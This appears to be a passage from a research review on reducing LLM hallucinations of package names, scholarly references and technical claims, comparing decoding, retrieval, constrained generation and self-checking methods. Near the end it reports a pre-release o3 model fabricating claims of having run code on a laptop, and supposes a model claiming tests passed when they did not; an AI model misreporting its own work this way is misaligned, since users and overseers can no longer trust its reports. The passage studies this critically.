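Suppose a real package name and an invented one each have a probability of 30 percent in the last layer, but in an early layer the real name had 10 percent and the invented one had 20. Ordinary sampling is equally likely to choose either. DoLa compares the two layers and scores the real name higher, because its probability tripled while the invented name's rose by half. The method depends on later layers adding factual knowledge to the surface patterns of earlier ones. If the later layers have learned only what package names tend to look like, the comparison has no factual knowledge to draw on.

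Two further methods intervene only at certain points during generation. Active layer-contrastive decoding applies DoLa only where the model is uncertain. Nudging switches to a second model when the first model's most likely token has a probability below 40 percent.

The table gives average rates of invented packages, with every combination of model and language weighted equally. The last column leaves out the two DeepSeek models and comes from the individual results that Djire and colleagues report.

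| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Self-Refine | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% |

Whether DoLa transfers depends heavily on the model. With DoLa, the smaller DeepSeek model invented packages at rates of 84 to 91 percent, compared with 30 to 49 percent under ordinary sampling. On the other six models, the average fell from 29.3 to 23.1 percent. Leaving out the worst models after seeing the results favors the method, but all four methods from factual prose showed the same pattern, reducing the average on the other six models and increasing it on DeepSeek.

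Even on those six models, DoLa did slightly worse than greedy decoding, which assumes nothing about where a model stores facts. The greedy results are somewhat doubtful because the figures for greedy decoding and ordinary sampling are identical in all four languages for Llama-8B and the larger DeepSeek model, which would be very unlikely if the runs were separate. With Llama-8B also excluded, greedy decoding averages 20.0 percent and DoLa 22.1, so DoLa still does worse. DoLa also ran with a penalty on repeated text, which the listed settings for greedy decoding do not include, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contrasting layers.

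Nudging looks less impressive given how few packages the models still name. In Python, the eight models together named about 80,000 packages under ordinary sampling and about 18,000 with nudging. The rates that Djire and colleagues report imply that the number of valid packages fell by about 77 percent with nudging, 36 percent with greedy decoding and 12 percent with retrieval. Many of the lost packages may not have been useful, because some models list a dozen for a task that needs one. Greedy decoding ranked first on the researchers' utility score, followed by Self-Refine and then nudging.

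### Retrieval from package registries

In the study by Djire and colleagues, retrieval had the lowest average rate of invented packages. The average rate in Python, Ruby and Rust fell from about 32 to 12 percent. Retrieval puts registry entries in the prompt, so the model can copy a real name instead of recalling one.

In JavaScript, however, the average rose from 23 to 36 percent, and seven of the eight models got worse. The smallest Gemma model went from 34 to 61 percent. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the way they searched it. The benefit of retrieval therefore did not carry over between programming languages, even though the output type, models and procedure were the same.

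According to the abstract, retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but according to the body of the paper, it had the lowest rate of any method in 19. The individual results support the count of 19. Retrieval had a lower rate than ordinary sampling in 24 combinations, and the exceptions were seven in JavaScript and one in Rust.

The test may also overstate the benefit of retrieval. Djire and colleagues created each task from the registry's description of a popular package, so searching with the task has a good chance of returning that package. Real requests are less likely to resemble a registry entry. Retrieval had little effect for most models in a different test by Liu and colleagues, in which another model keeps generating new programming requests to provoke inventions. The relative reduction was 31 percent for DeepSeek-Coder but 10 percent or less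 for each of the other four models, and the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder rose slightly.

Outside information is more useful when the user's request contains an invented name. Djire and colleagues wrote 1,000 requests per language that told the model to install and use a nonexistent package. These requests raised the larger Gemma model's hallucination rate in Python from 12 to 77 percent under ordinary sampling. The rate was 79 percent with greedy decoding and 89 percent with DoLa, but 38 percent with Self-Refine and 11 percent with retrieval. Decoding rules work with the names that are already probable under the model, and including a name in the request makes it probable. Either retrieval or Self-Refine had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations.

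### Blocking invented names during generation

Retrieval gives a model real names but does not force it to use them. PackMonitor, built by Liu and colleagues, prevents the model from completing an invented package name in certain places.

The software contains a letter-by-letter map of all 706,618 package names in Python's registry. It does nothing until the model writes `pip install`, the command that installs a Python package. It then sets the probability of every token that could not lead to a real name to zero, and lets the model end the name only where a real one ends. Once the command is complete, the software stops restricting tokens until the next install command.

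The rate of invented packages after `pip install` fell to zero with the system on all five models that Liu and colleagues tested. The models still produced many package names. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, produced 1,692 real ones without the system and 1,648 with it. Generation took 7 to 28 percent longer with the system.

This result follows from how the system works, so it holds for any model as long as the list is complete. But the guarantee covers only whether a package exists. Suppose a model is about to write `google-protobuf`. PackMonitor allows `google-`, because many real packages begin that way, and then blocks the rest. The model cannot go back and write `protobuf`, so it has to finish with another real name that starts with `google-`, which probably has nothing to do with the task. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the substituted packages suited the request.

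PackMonitor also takes away the option to abstain. Its rules require at least one real package name after `pip install`, so a model that has started the command cannot leave it unfinished or decline to name a package. In factual question answering, this would be like forcing a model to name a real person whenever it starts to answer a "who" question. Many of its answers would be wrong even though the people named exist.

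The guarantee does not cover safety either, because a registry contains whatever people have put there. Krishna and colleagues found that a security engineer had registered the name `arangodb` in the Ruby registry as a harmless placeholder, with a warning to anyone who had installed it on ChatGPT's advice without checking. A Ruby version of PackMonitor would accept that package as valid, as it would a malicious one.

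The current version does not check import statements, configuration files or packages that the model mentions in prose. Liu and colleagues found no change in scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. This confirms that the system does not change ordinary code, but also means it offers no protection there.

### From package lists to complete programs

Most of these results concern lists of packages or install commands, but developers usually want a program. Two of the studies tested whether improvements on lists carry over to programs.

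Djire and colleagues left retrieval out of their test on complete programs because their version of it affected only package recommendations. In that test, Self-Refine produced more package references than any other method, with increases in both valid and invented ones. Users would therefore have seen more invented packages, especially in JavaScript, though the proportion of references that were invented did not necessarily rise. Contrastive decoding reduced both counts, which suggests that it mostly made the models use fewer packages.

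Decoding rules also caused syntax errors in programs. A reader can usually still follow a sentence if the software replaces one word, but one wrong token can stop a program from running. With nudging, 29 percent of the Rust programs from the larger DeepSeek model contained syntax errors. Ordinary sampling and greedy decoding produced almost none on six of the eight models.

The other study trained a mitigation on one kind of output and tested it on others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, developed BOUND, a method that changes a small part of the model. It finds the five weight matrices (blocks of the model's internal numbers) that most affect whether the model produces invented package names rather than real ones. It then trains a small add-on to those matrices, using 50 requests for package lists. The training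 rewards real names, penalises invented ones and keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original.

The researchers used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose Python requests that had repeatedly led each model to invent packages. The table gives averages over the three models on requests not used in training.

| Output | Rate before | Rate after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
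| Package lists | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
| Complete programs | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

This is the clearest evidence of partial transfer within code. Every row uses the same models and source of requests, and every rate is per package, although the second and third rows use a sample of 100 requests per model. The effect shrinks as the output becomes less like the lists used in training. In complete programs, the relative reduction ranged from 4 percent for DeepSeek-Coder to 20 percent for Qwen3. The share of answers with at least one real package stayed about the same or rose on average, so the models did not achieve these reductions by no longer naming packages.

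The measurement may partly explain the weak result for programs. A program imports modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it, as with `google.protobuf` and `protobuf`. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the unedited model which package each import belonged to. If that model invented a package name, the error was counted against the edited model. They themselves suggest that training on package names affects programs less directly because inventions in programs often start with a module.

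Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, transferred much less well. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the same lists of real packages, its rate of invented packages on new list requests fell from 43 to 35 percent. On `pip install` requests the rate was zero because the model had stopped naming any packages, real or invented, in that format. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier used fine-tuning to cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16 to under 3 percent, but the share of HumanEval problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 73 to 46 percent.

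## Invented references

Anyone can check a reference against scholarly databases, much as a developer checks a package name against a registry. But a package name either exists or doesn't, whereas a reference has a title, authors, a year, a journal and page numbers, and any of these can be wrong.

### How a reference goes wrong

Language models sometimes invent entire references. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for recent computer science papers. One reply was "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", with four named authors and a real journal, but Niimi found no such paper.

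Other references attach real authors to a false title. In another of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent marketing paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the surnames it listed appear on a 2007 article, the title begins like that of a 2005 article by other people, and the journal is real.

A third kind of error is citing a real work with false details. GPT-4.1 cited a well-known 2020 paper on retrieval with the correct title and most of its authors, but gave the wrong year (2023), journal and page numbers. A reader could still find this paper by searching for its title.

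Of the 100 references that Niimi checked by hand, 17 were wholly invented, 68 cited real works with at least one detail wrong, and 15 were correct. The hallucination rate is therefore 17 or 85 percent, depending on whether false details count.

Automated audits also differ on which flawed references count as real. Suppose a reference has the right title, year and journal, but all the authors are wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts any reference with at least 80 points as real, including this one. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) uses slightly different weights that also give it 80 points, but requires 85, so it would label the reference "unresolved".

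### One entry, field by field

BibTeX is a text format that stores each part of a reference in a labelled field. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers in four scientific fields. The prompt gave the title and usually only the first author, and all three models could search the web.

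One of the papers was "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks". Gemini gave the correct title, authors, year (2012) and conference proceedings, but listed the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that models may retain a paper's length but not its position in the volume.

The table shows how often each field was correct. Popular papers are highly cited works from 2010 to 2022, and recent papers date from 2025 or 2026. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, when GPT-5 and Claude could also use a tool that looks up database records.

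| Field | All papers | Popular | Recent | Change with lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% | −0.1 |
| Author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% | +0.4 |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% | +0.9 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% | +0.1 |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% | +9.0 |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% | +1.6 |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% | +7.9 |
| DOI (permanent identifier) | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% | +7.2 |
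| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% | +19.1 |

Errors are most common in the numerical fields, especially for recent papers. The author figure overstates accuracy because it is based only on the first author's surname, which the prompt supplied. Requiring every surname to match lowers accuracy by 11 points. Most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

Only 51 percent of the entries were correct in every field, but most of the errors were omissions, which are a form of abstention and don't mislead readers. Of all fields, 10.1 percent were missing, 3.5 percent were partly right, 1.8 percent were invented and 1.0 percent came from a different paper.

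Mixing up two papers was rare, but this error is harder to notice. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked for a 2016 abstract about a kidney operation, GPT-5 returned another 2016 paper by the same first author on the same disease, with a volume, issue and page range that fitted the wrong journal. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 14 had three or more fields from a different paper, while 895 had one or two wrong fields.

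### What the lookup tool changed

The lookup tool, clibib, takes an identifier, a web address or a title and returns a record from publishers' databases. In the first test, GPT-5 and Claude searched for the paper and then called the tool themselves. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9 to 85.3 percent. The models filled in 49 percent of the missing fields but corrected only 18 percent of the invented ones and 15 percent of those taken from another paper. If a model has found the wrong paper, it will also look up the wrong record. The models also introduced errors into 4.8 percent of the fields that had been correct.

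In the second test, software fetched the record and the model revised its entry to match. This raised the share of correct fields across all three models from 83.6 to 91.5 percent, and the share of fully correct entries from 51 to 78 percent. The largest gains were in issue numbers (22 points), DOIs (15) and page numbers (13). Only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision. But the software appears to have taken each paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark's data, so it started from the right paper. In the first test, the models had to find the paper themselves, as they would in ordinary use. Some of the second method's advantage probably comes from this difference. Neither version addresses content-grounding failures, which web search reduces less than it reduces reference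 failures.

### Rates without search

The usual historical baseline comes from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 55 percent of the GPT-3.5 references in that study were invented, compared with 18 percent of those from GPT-4.

Naser tested ten mostly small and mid-sized models without web search and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

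These rates probably count many real references as hallucinated. About 58 percent of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated fell just short of the threshold for a match. Another model searched the web for 75 of these near matches and found that 71 were real. Counting all the near matches as real lowers the overall rate from 42 to 17 percent, with individual models ranging from 9 to 24 percent.

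The rates may be too low in another respect. In some tasks, the models only had to choose five papers from a list of real ones, and the total appears to include these choices. This would explain why the reported rates are so much higher for the tasks in which models recalled papers from memory, at 55 percent for influential older papers and 74 percent for recent ones. Including the choices would also favour models that recalled few papers, because the choices would make up more of their total. The two GPT-5 models, which had the lowest hallucination rates, supplied about half as many references as most of the others.

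The newest figures come from Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5, without search access, the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each. They ran every request at both low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

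| Reasoning effort | References supplied | Matched a publication | Possible match | No acceptable match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 78.3% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| High | 19,986 | 84.8% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

More reasoning cut the share of references with no acceptable match in the databases by 45 percent. The model supplied almost as many references as before, so the improvement did not come from abstaining. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack, and a match shows only that a work exists, not that it is relevant.

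### Telling a model to cite only what it is sure of

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of telling a model to cite only works it is sure exist, or of letting it return fewer references than the user requested. Several studies used similar instructions, but none compared results with and without them.

Naser told every model to "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and, in the next sentence, to list at least eight. A model that was confident of only three papers could not follow both instructions. The high rates of invented references when models recalled papers from memory suggest that asking for confidence was far from enough, but the rates might have been higher without it.

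Naser also ran a control in which the prompt told models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that models invent references only when a user asks for them, but the result shows that they can follow a complete ban on citations, which removes real references as well as invented ones.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers per topic and told it to leave a field, such as the page number, empty if it was unsure. The prompt did not offer the option of naming fewer than five papers. Of the 100 records, 85 contained false information.

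Zhao and colleagues tested four models, again without search, and varied the number of references they requested. They asked for a paragraph answering a research question with exactly five references, or for a survey of related work with eight. A third version requested five references from a set period, typically the last five years. The table gives averages per answer, calculated from their published rates.

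| Model | Five references: supplied / confirmed | Eight, as a survey | Five, from a set period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 5.0 / 1.9 | 8.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 / 1.2 | 7.6 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 / 0.3 | 8.0 / 0.3 | 5.0 / 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.0 / 0.4 | 7.3 / 0.1 | 5.0 / 0.1 |

Asking for more references had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet's confirmed references doubled, while Qwen's fell. The survey request also changed the task and may have prompted Claude to name well-known papers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for more references.

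When the prompt set a period, the models almost always kept to the dates and supplied all five references, but far fewer of these were real. GPT-4o supplied five references per answer, and the researchers could confirm only about one in fifty. The models met the prompt's requirements for number, format and dates by inventing papers. A model allowed to return two references might have returned two real ones, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

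The researchers checked 35 unconfirmed ("unresolved") references by hand. They found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but could not determine whether the other 15 existed.

### Asking the model about its own references

Another approach is to let the model produce a reference and then question it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of this approach on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three Llama 2 models. They asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to check whether it existed. On a sample of 100 titles, the search results matched each of four human experts' judgments at least 99 times.

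In the direct check, the researchers asked the model ten times whether the reference exists and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. They used three wordings. One was the plain question, another added that a language model had produced the reference, and the last also listed other references for comparison. Li and Gao's yes-or-no questions about packages are a similar check.

The indirect check asks who wrote the paper.

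1. In three separate sessions, the model names the authors of the same title.
2. The model then compares the lists in pairs and estimates how much they overlap, from 0 to 100 percent.
3. The average overlap is the score, and a low score suggests that the reference is invented.

One of the titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked whether the paper exists, the model can answer "yes" every time. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions instead of yes-or-no answers. Two invented answers can easily match if each is a "yes", but are unlikely to match if each is a list of names.

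Agrawal and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references but often recalled who wrote the real ones. They conclude that changing how models generate text could reduce invented references, perhaps without retraining.

The check can catch an invented title, but not a wrong page number on a real paper. A real but obscure paper may also fail the check because the model has learned its title but not its authors, and rejecting that paper would be over-abstention.

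A simpler check, tested later on newer models, is to repeat the whole request and see which references recur. Naser ran each request three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 29 percent matched a real publication, compared with 89 percent of those it gave at least twice. The match rate was also higher when models agreed, rising from 17 percent for titles that only one model gave to 96 percent for titles that three or more gave. These gaps may be inflated, because the counts may include papers that the models chose from a supplied list, which were all real and likely to recur.

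The GPT-5.5 results of Mobini and colleagues allow a similar calculation without that problem, because no request supplied a list. In an average low-effort list of 20 references, about 7.3 also appeared in the high-effort list for the same paper. About 89 percent of these repeated references matched a real publication, compared with about 72 percent of the rest. Keeping only the repeated references would cut the number without a confirmed match from about 4.3 to 0.8 per list, but would also discard about 9 of the 16 confirmed ones.

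This filter removes 81 percent of the unconfirmed references and 58 percent of the confirmed ones, which gives it a score of about 0.23 on the targeting measure used for factual questions and packages. Many topics have far more than 20 relevant papers, so a model can give two different lists of mostly real papers. As models invent fewer references, a larger share of what this filter discards will be real.

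Mobini and colleagues also searched GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning for signs of self-checking. Mentions of checking whether a reference exists were more common at high effort. At a given effort level, however, reference lists whose summaries mentioned checking were not consistently more accurate, so such a mention is not evidence that the references are real. The summaries omit much of the model's reasoning, so these results do not show that checking is useless.

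### Citation counts and when to abstain

A model is more likely to memorize a paper that many other texts mention. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often each paper appeared in the training data. He then compared the bibliographic records GPT-4.1 generated with the true ones, using a text-similarity score on which 1 is a near-perfect match. Niimi left wholly invented papers out of this comparison because they have no true record.

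Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

which gives about 0.33 for a paper with 10 citations and 0.74 for one with 1,000. Even a fairly high score can hide serious errors. One record scored 0.80 with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages.

Niimi identifies two citation thresholds. The first, about 90, is the midpoint of a fitted curve, and Niimi interprets it as the start of a shift from invention to recall. Above the second, about 1,200, Niimi describes records as nearly verbatim. The second threshold is weak because it is the citation count of a single paper, the least cited in the group of near-perfect records. Records for several papers with more citations still had errors, including one with 19,612. The model seems to have blended two famous papers on the same subject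 that have the same lead author and almost the same title. The study also covers only one model and 100 records. However, Niimi reports that *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invent references, in a sample of 1,000.

Among the partly wrong records, the title and first author became reliable at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular, but the cause may be the prompt, which was for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four partly wrong records that Niimi prints as error cases are also dated 2023.

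These results suggest that a model should decide separately for each field of a citation whether to abstain. For a moderately cited paper, it could give the title and first author and leave the volume and pages blank. A user can find the paper from the title, and a wrong page number adds nothing.

Citation counts are less useful for deciding whether to name a paper at all. The model does not normally have the count, and software that looks it up has already found the paper and can copy the correct record. A developer could instead require a lookup for recent or specialised work and allow recall for famous papers. Even for famous papers, recall may be a poor choice when search is available. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 answered 49 requests without searching, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85 percent of the fields right, compared with its average of 92 percent for all popular papers.

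Abstaining on little-cited papers would lower the hallucination rate, but it would also make the models' reference lists favour famous papers even more. The real papers cited by the models in Naser's study already had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields.

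## Invented technical claims

A reader can look up a package name or a reference as a single item. A technical explanation combines many claims about mechanisms, parameters and measured values, most of which may be true. Language models also produce claims about their own work, such as having run the tests or read a file. A reader can check a mechanism in a textbook, but needs a record of what the software did to check whether the tests ran.

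### One wrong term in a sound explanation

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. An answer to a question about the science of immortality explained that cells have a small chance of miscopying their DNA each time they replicate. The researchers had a language model change "DNA" to "RNA". The altered answer still reads well, and someone who knows little biology could easily miss the mistake.

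"I don't know" is a poor substitute for a technical explanation when the model would get nearly all of it right. Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose that a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a stated threshold. If the threshold is 75 percent and the explanation counts as one answer, the model should decline to give it, even though each claim would pass separately. On average, declining would withhold 9.5 right claims to avoid 0.5 wrong ones.

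In technical prose, permission to admit uncertainty would therefore have to apply to individual claims, for example by letting the model write "I am not sure of the default timeout" and carry on. Both this and self-checking help only if the model can tell which claims are doubtful.

ReFACT, which tests a closely related ability, contains 1,001 science questions, each with a sound answer and an altered one. The alteration reverses a statement in 527 cases and swaps a term in 474. Human annotators confirmed that each altered answer was plausible and false. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on several tasks. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had the best average.

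| Task | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a single answer is correct | 67% |
| Choose the correct answer from a pair | 60% |
| Find the reversed sentence | 66% |
| Find the swapped term | 47% |
| Restore the original term, given its position | 28% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the first two tasks. The model was also told that an error existed before it had to find one, and a model reviewing its own draft would not have this information.

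A self-checking prompt asks a model to notice an error, find it and fix it. GPT-4o noticed 66 percent of the altered answers, and its success rates for finding and fixing swapped terms were 47 and 28 percent. If success at each step were independent, it would repair about 9 percent of swapped terms (0.66 × 0.47 × 0.28). If the same easy cases succeeded at every step, the figure could reach 28 percent. Both are rough estimates, and the last step required the exact original wording, so some acceptable repairs may have counted as failures.

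The reported figures imply that GPT-4o also rejected about 32 percent of the sound answers. If it reviewed 100 explanations, 10 of which contained an error, it would flag about 7 of those 10 but also about 29 of the 90 sound ones, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. A model that then revised everything it had flagged could easily add more errors than it removed. When models failed to find a swapped term, about 91 percent of their wrong selections did not overlap the error.

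Wang and colleagues emphasise that comparing two answers was harder than judging one. When GPT-4o saw the answers side by side, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Accuracy fell less, from 67 to 60 percent. F1 may have fallen more partly because GPT-4o favoured one position. Its precision and recall fit a model that chose the same position, A or B, in more than eight pairs out of ten, and such a lopsided pattern lowers F1.

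GPT-4o would have done better than it did by comparing the two answers if it had judged each one separately and picked at random whenever its verdicts agreed. It would then have scored about 67 percent, the same as its accuracy on single answers. A developer who wants a model to choose between a draft and a revision might therefore ask about each one separately, or at least repeat the comparison with the order reversed. But the effect varied by model. Accuracy was lower on comparisons than on single answers for six of the nine models and higher for three, including Gemma-3-12B, which went from 65 to 71 percent.

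More elaborate prompts did not help much either. Adding worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma-3-27B's score on single answers from 0.71 to 0.64.

ReFACT is indirect evidence about self-checking because the models were looking for errors that another model had planted in human writing. A model's own inventions might be harder for it to catch, since whatever made a false claim seem likely during writing may still do so during review. They might also be easier to catch, if the model gives a different answer each time someone asks about the doubtful detail. Li and Gao's package method relies on asking such separate questions, which ReFACT does not test. Attaching a citation to each claim would not solve the problem either, because a model can cite a real paper that does not support the claim, as Fan and colleagues found in HalluHard.

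### Forbidding the model to express uncertainty

An experiment that its author posted to an online forum, without peer review, tested the effect of removing the escape hatch, using eight models and 5,470 responses. Most of the questions were about places that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Zynthoria?", and the right response was not to invent an answer.

With an ordinary system prompt, the models correctly declined to answer 88 percent of the time. The rate was similar, at 91 percent, when the prompt added "Try to answer even if uncertain." It fell to 65 percent with the prompt "You must provide direct answers. Do not say I don't know," to 54 percent with a stronger order never to refuse, and to 52 percent with a threat to shut down models that refused.

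The author attributes the sharp drop to the explicit ban on admitting ignorance. This is plausible, but the same prompt also demanded direct answers, and the experiment did not test the two instructions separately. The practical lesson for developers is much the same whichever instruction caused the drop, since prompts for customer service or report writing may well contain either one.

The author repeated the experiment with 30 questions about fictional drugs, legal cases and hardware. One asked for the mechanism of action of "Veritholam", one of the fictional drugs. Here too, the share of correct refusals fell when the prompt banned "I don't know", this time by 21.5 percentage points. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to answer when told never to refuse. The author reports combined results for the three new subjects.

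| Model | Geography | Medical, legal and technical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 36% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 14% | 57% |

Every model that invented places under this order invented drugs, cases or hardware less often. The author suggests this is because developers train models to be more careful about medical, legal and technical claims. Any such protection is fragile, since correct refusals in these subjects fell from 70.5 to 44.8 percent under the threat of shutdown, below the figure for geography.

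The right-hand column is much weaker evidence than the left. Its percentages are consistent with 14 responses per model, so 57 percent would be 8 out of 14, with a 95 percent interval from about 29 to 82 percent. Five models from five companies also have exactly the same score, which is odd. A few questions may have misled all five, or the scoring may have treated different responses alike. The Qwen figure for geography seems to be based on only seven responses.

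Scoring is a further weakness. The author used both a text-matching rule and a language model as judge. Agreement between the two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 for geography but only 0.08 for the other subjects, where the author relied on the judge. In addition, the agent that carried out the experiment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that did best. The author responds to this possible bias by pointing to the text-matching rule, but that defence does not cover the technical questions.

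When the models in the experiment were ordered never to refuse, having them first answer three real geography questions raised correct refusals in geography from 54 to 72 percent. The same mitigation apparently backfired in medicine. After the models answered three real questions about drugs, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 70.5 percent across medicine, law and hardware without those questions. The author suspects that answering medical questions successfully encourages a model to keep acting as a medical expert, but part of the gap may come from medicine being harder than the other two subjects.

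This experiment is closer to a transfer test than most because it gave the same models the same prompts in different subjects. It supports the view that letting models admit ignorance matters for technical questions as well as trivia. But recognising a wholly fictional drug is easier than noticing that one has forgotten a detail about a real drug. The scoring also rewards a model for declining to answer, but doesn't measure how often it would decline questions about real things under the same prompts.

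Strong models rarely treat fictional subjects as real when nobody pressures them. *Score Calculation*, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The best models gave moderately or extensively hallucinated answers to at most 0.5 percent of the prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65 percent. A model with a low rate on this kind of test may still invent details when it explains real organisms.

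### Short answers in six subjects

The AA-Omniscience benchmark lets us compare subjects while keeping the output format fixed. In all six domains, Jackson and colleagues ask for a short answer, give models the same option to abstain, and provide no search or other tools.

In the original results from November 2025, the best model depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

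These rankings do not show that hallucination rates differ by subject, because their score, right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, combines knowledge with avoiding wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 law questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. On 100 software questions, it gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and declines 70. It scores 10 in both subjects, but its hallucination rate, which the benchmark defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is 50 percent in law (30 of 60) and 12.5 percent in software (10 of 80).

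The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has the same limitation. Its subject chart colours each model by how it compares with other models in that subject. A model could therefore appear green in law and red in software even if it invents less in software, because other models might do better still there. The hallucination rates on the page are for all subjects together.

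The most cautious model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an overall hallucination rate of 4 percent, which limits how much its rate can differ between subjects. If software questions made up a sixth of those it failed to answer correctly, its rate in software could be at most 24 percent, even if all its wrong answers were about software. At least one current model therefore seems to abstain readily in all the large subjects when it only has to give a short answer.

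That is useful evidence that abstention can carry over between subjects, but it does not show that abstention carries over to longer technical explanations. The effect of the prompt is also unknown, because every model was told in every subject that it could decline to answer. Without a run that omits this wording, nobody can tell whether it helps more in law than in software or whether the model would have declined anyway.

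In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues argue that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. This distinction makes sense as long as the user can tell whether the attempt failed. If a model writes faulty code and then claims that the tests passed, the user doesn't get the warning that would have made the attempt safe.

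### Claims about the model's own work

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often made up actions it claimed to have taken. In one case, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, which it had no way of doing. The example shows why models need an alternative to "I don't know" for this kind of claim. That would have been an odd reply to a question about how o3 got its numbers, so the model needed to be able to write "I did not run any code" instead.

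False claims about completed work also have a partly different cause from forgotten facts. A model that invents a date may never have learned the right one. When a model uses tools, the commands it issued and the results it received are normally in the text it is working from, so it does not have to recall anything from training. The task is similar in that respect to the questions that came with a document in Hintsanen's test, where an instruction to abstain removed nearly all hallucinations. It is reasonable to expect a similar instruction to work well for reports of completed actions, but Hintsanen tested questions about texts, not about the model's own actions.

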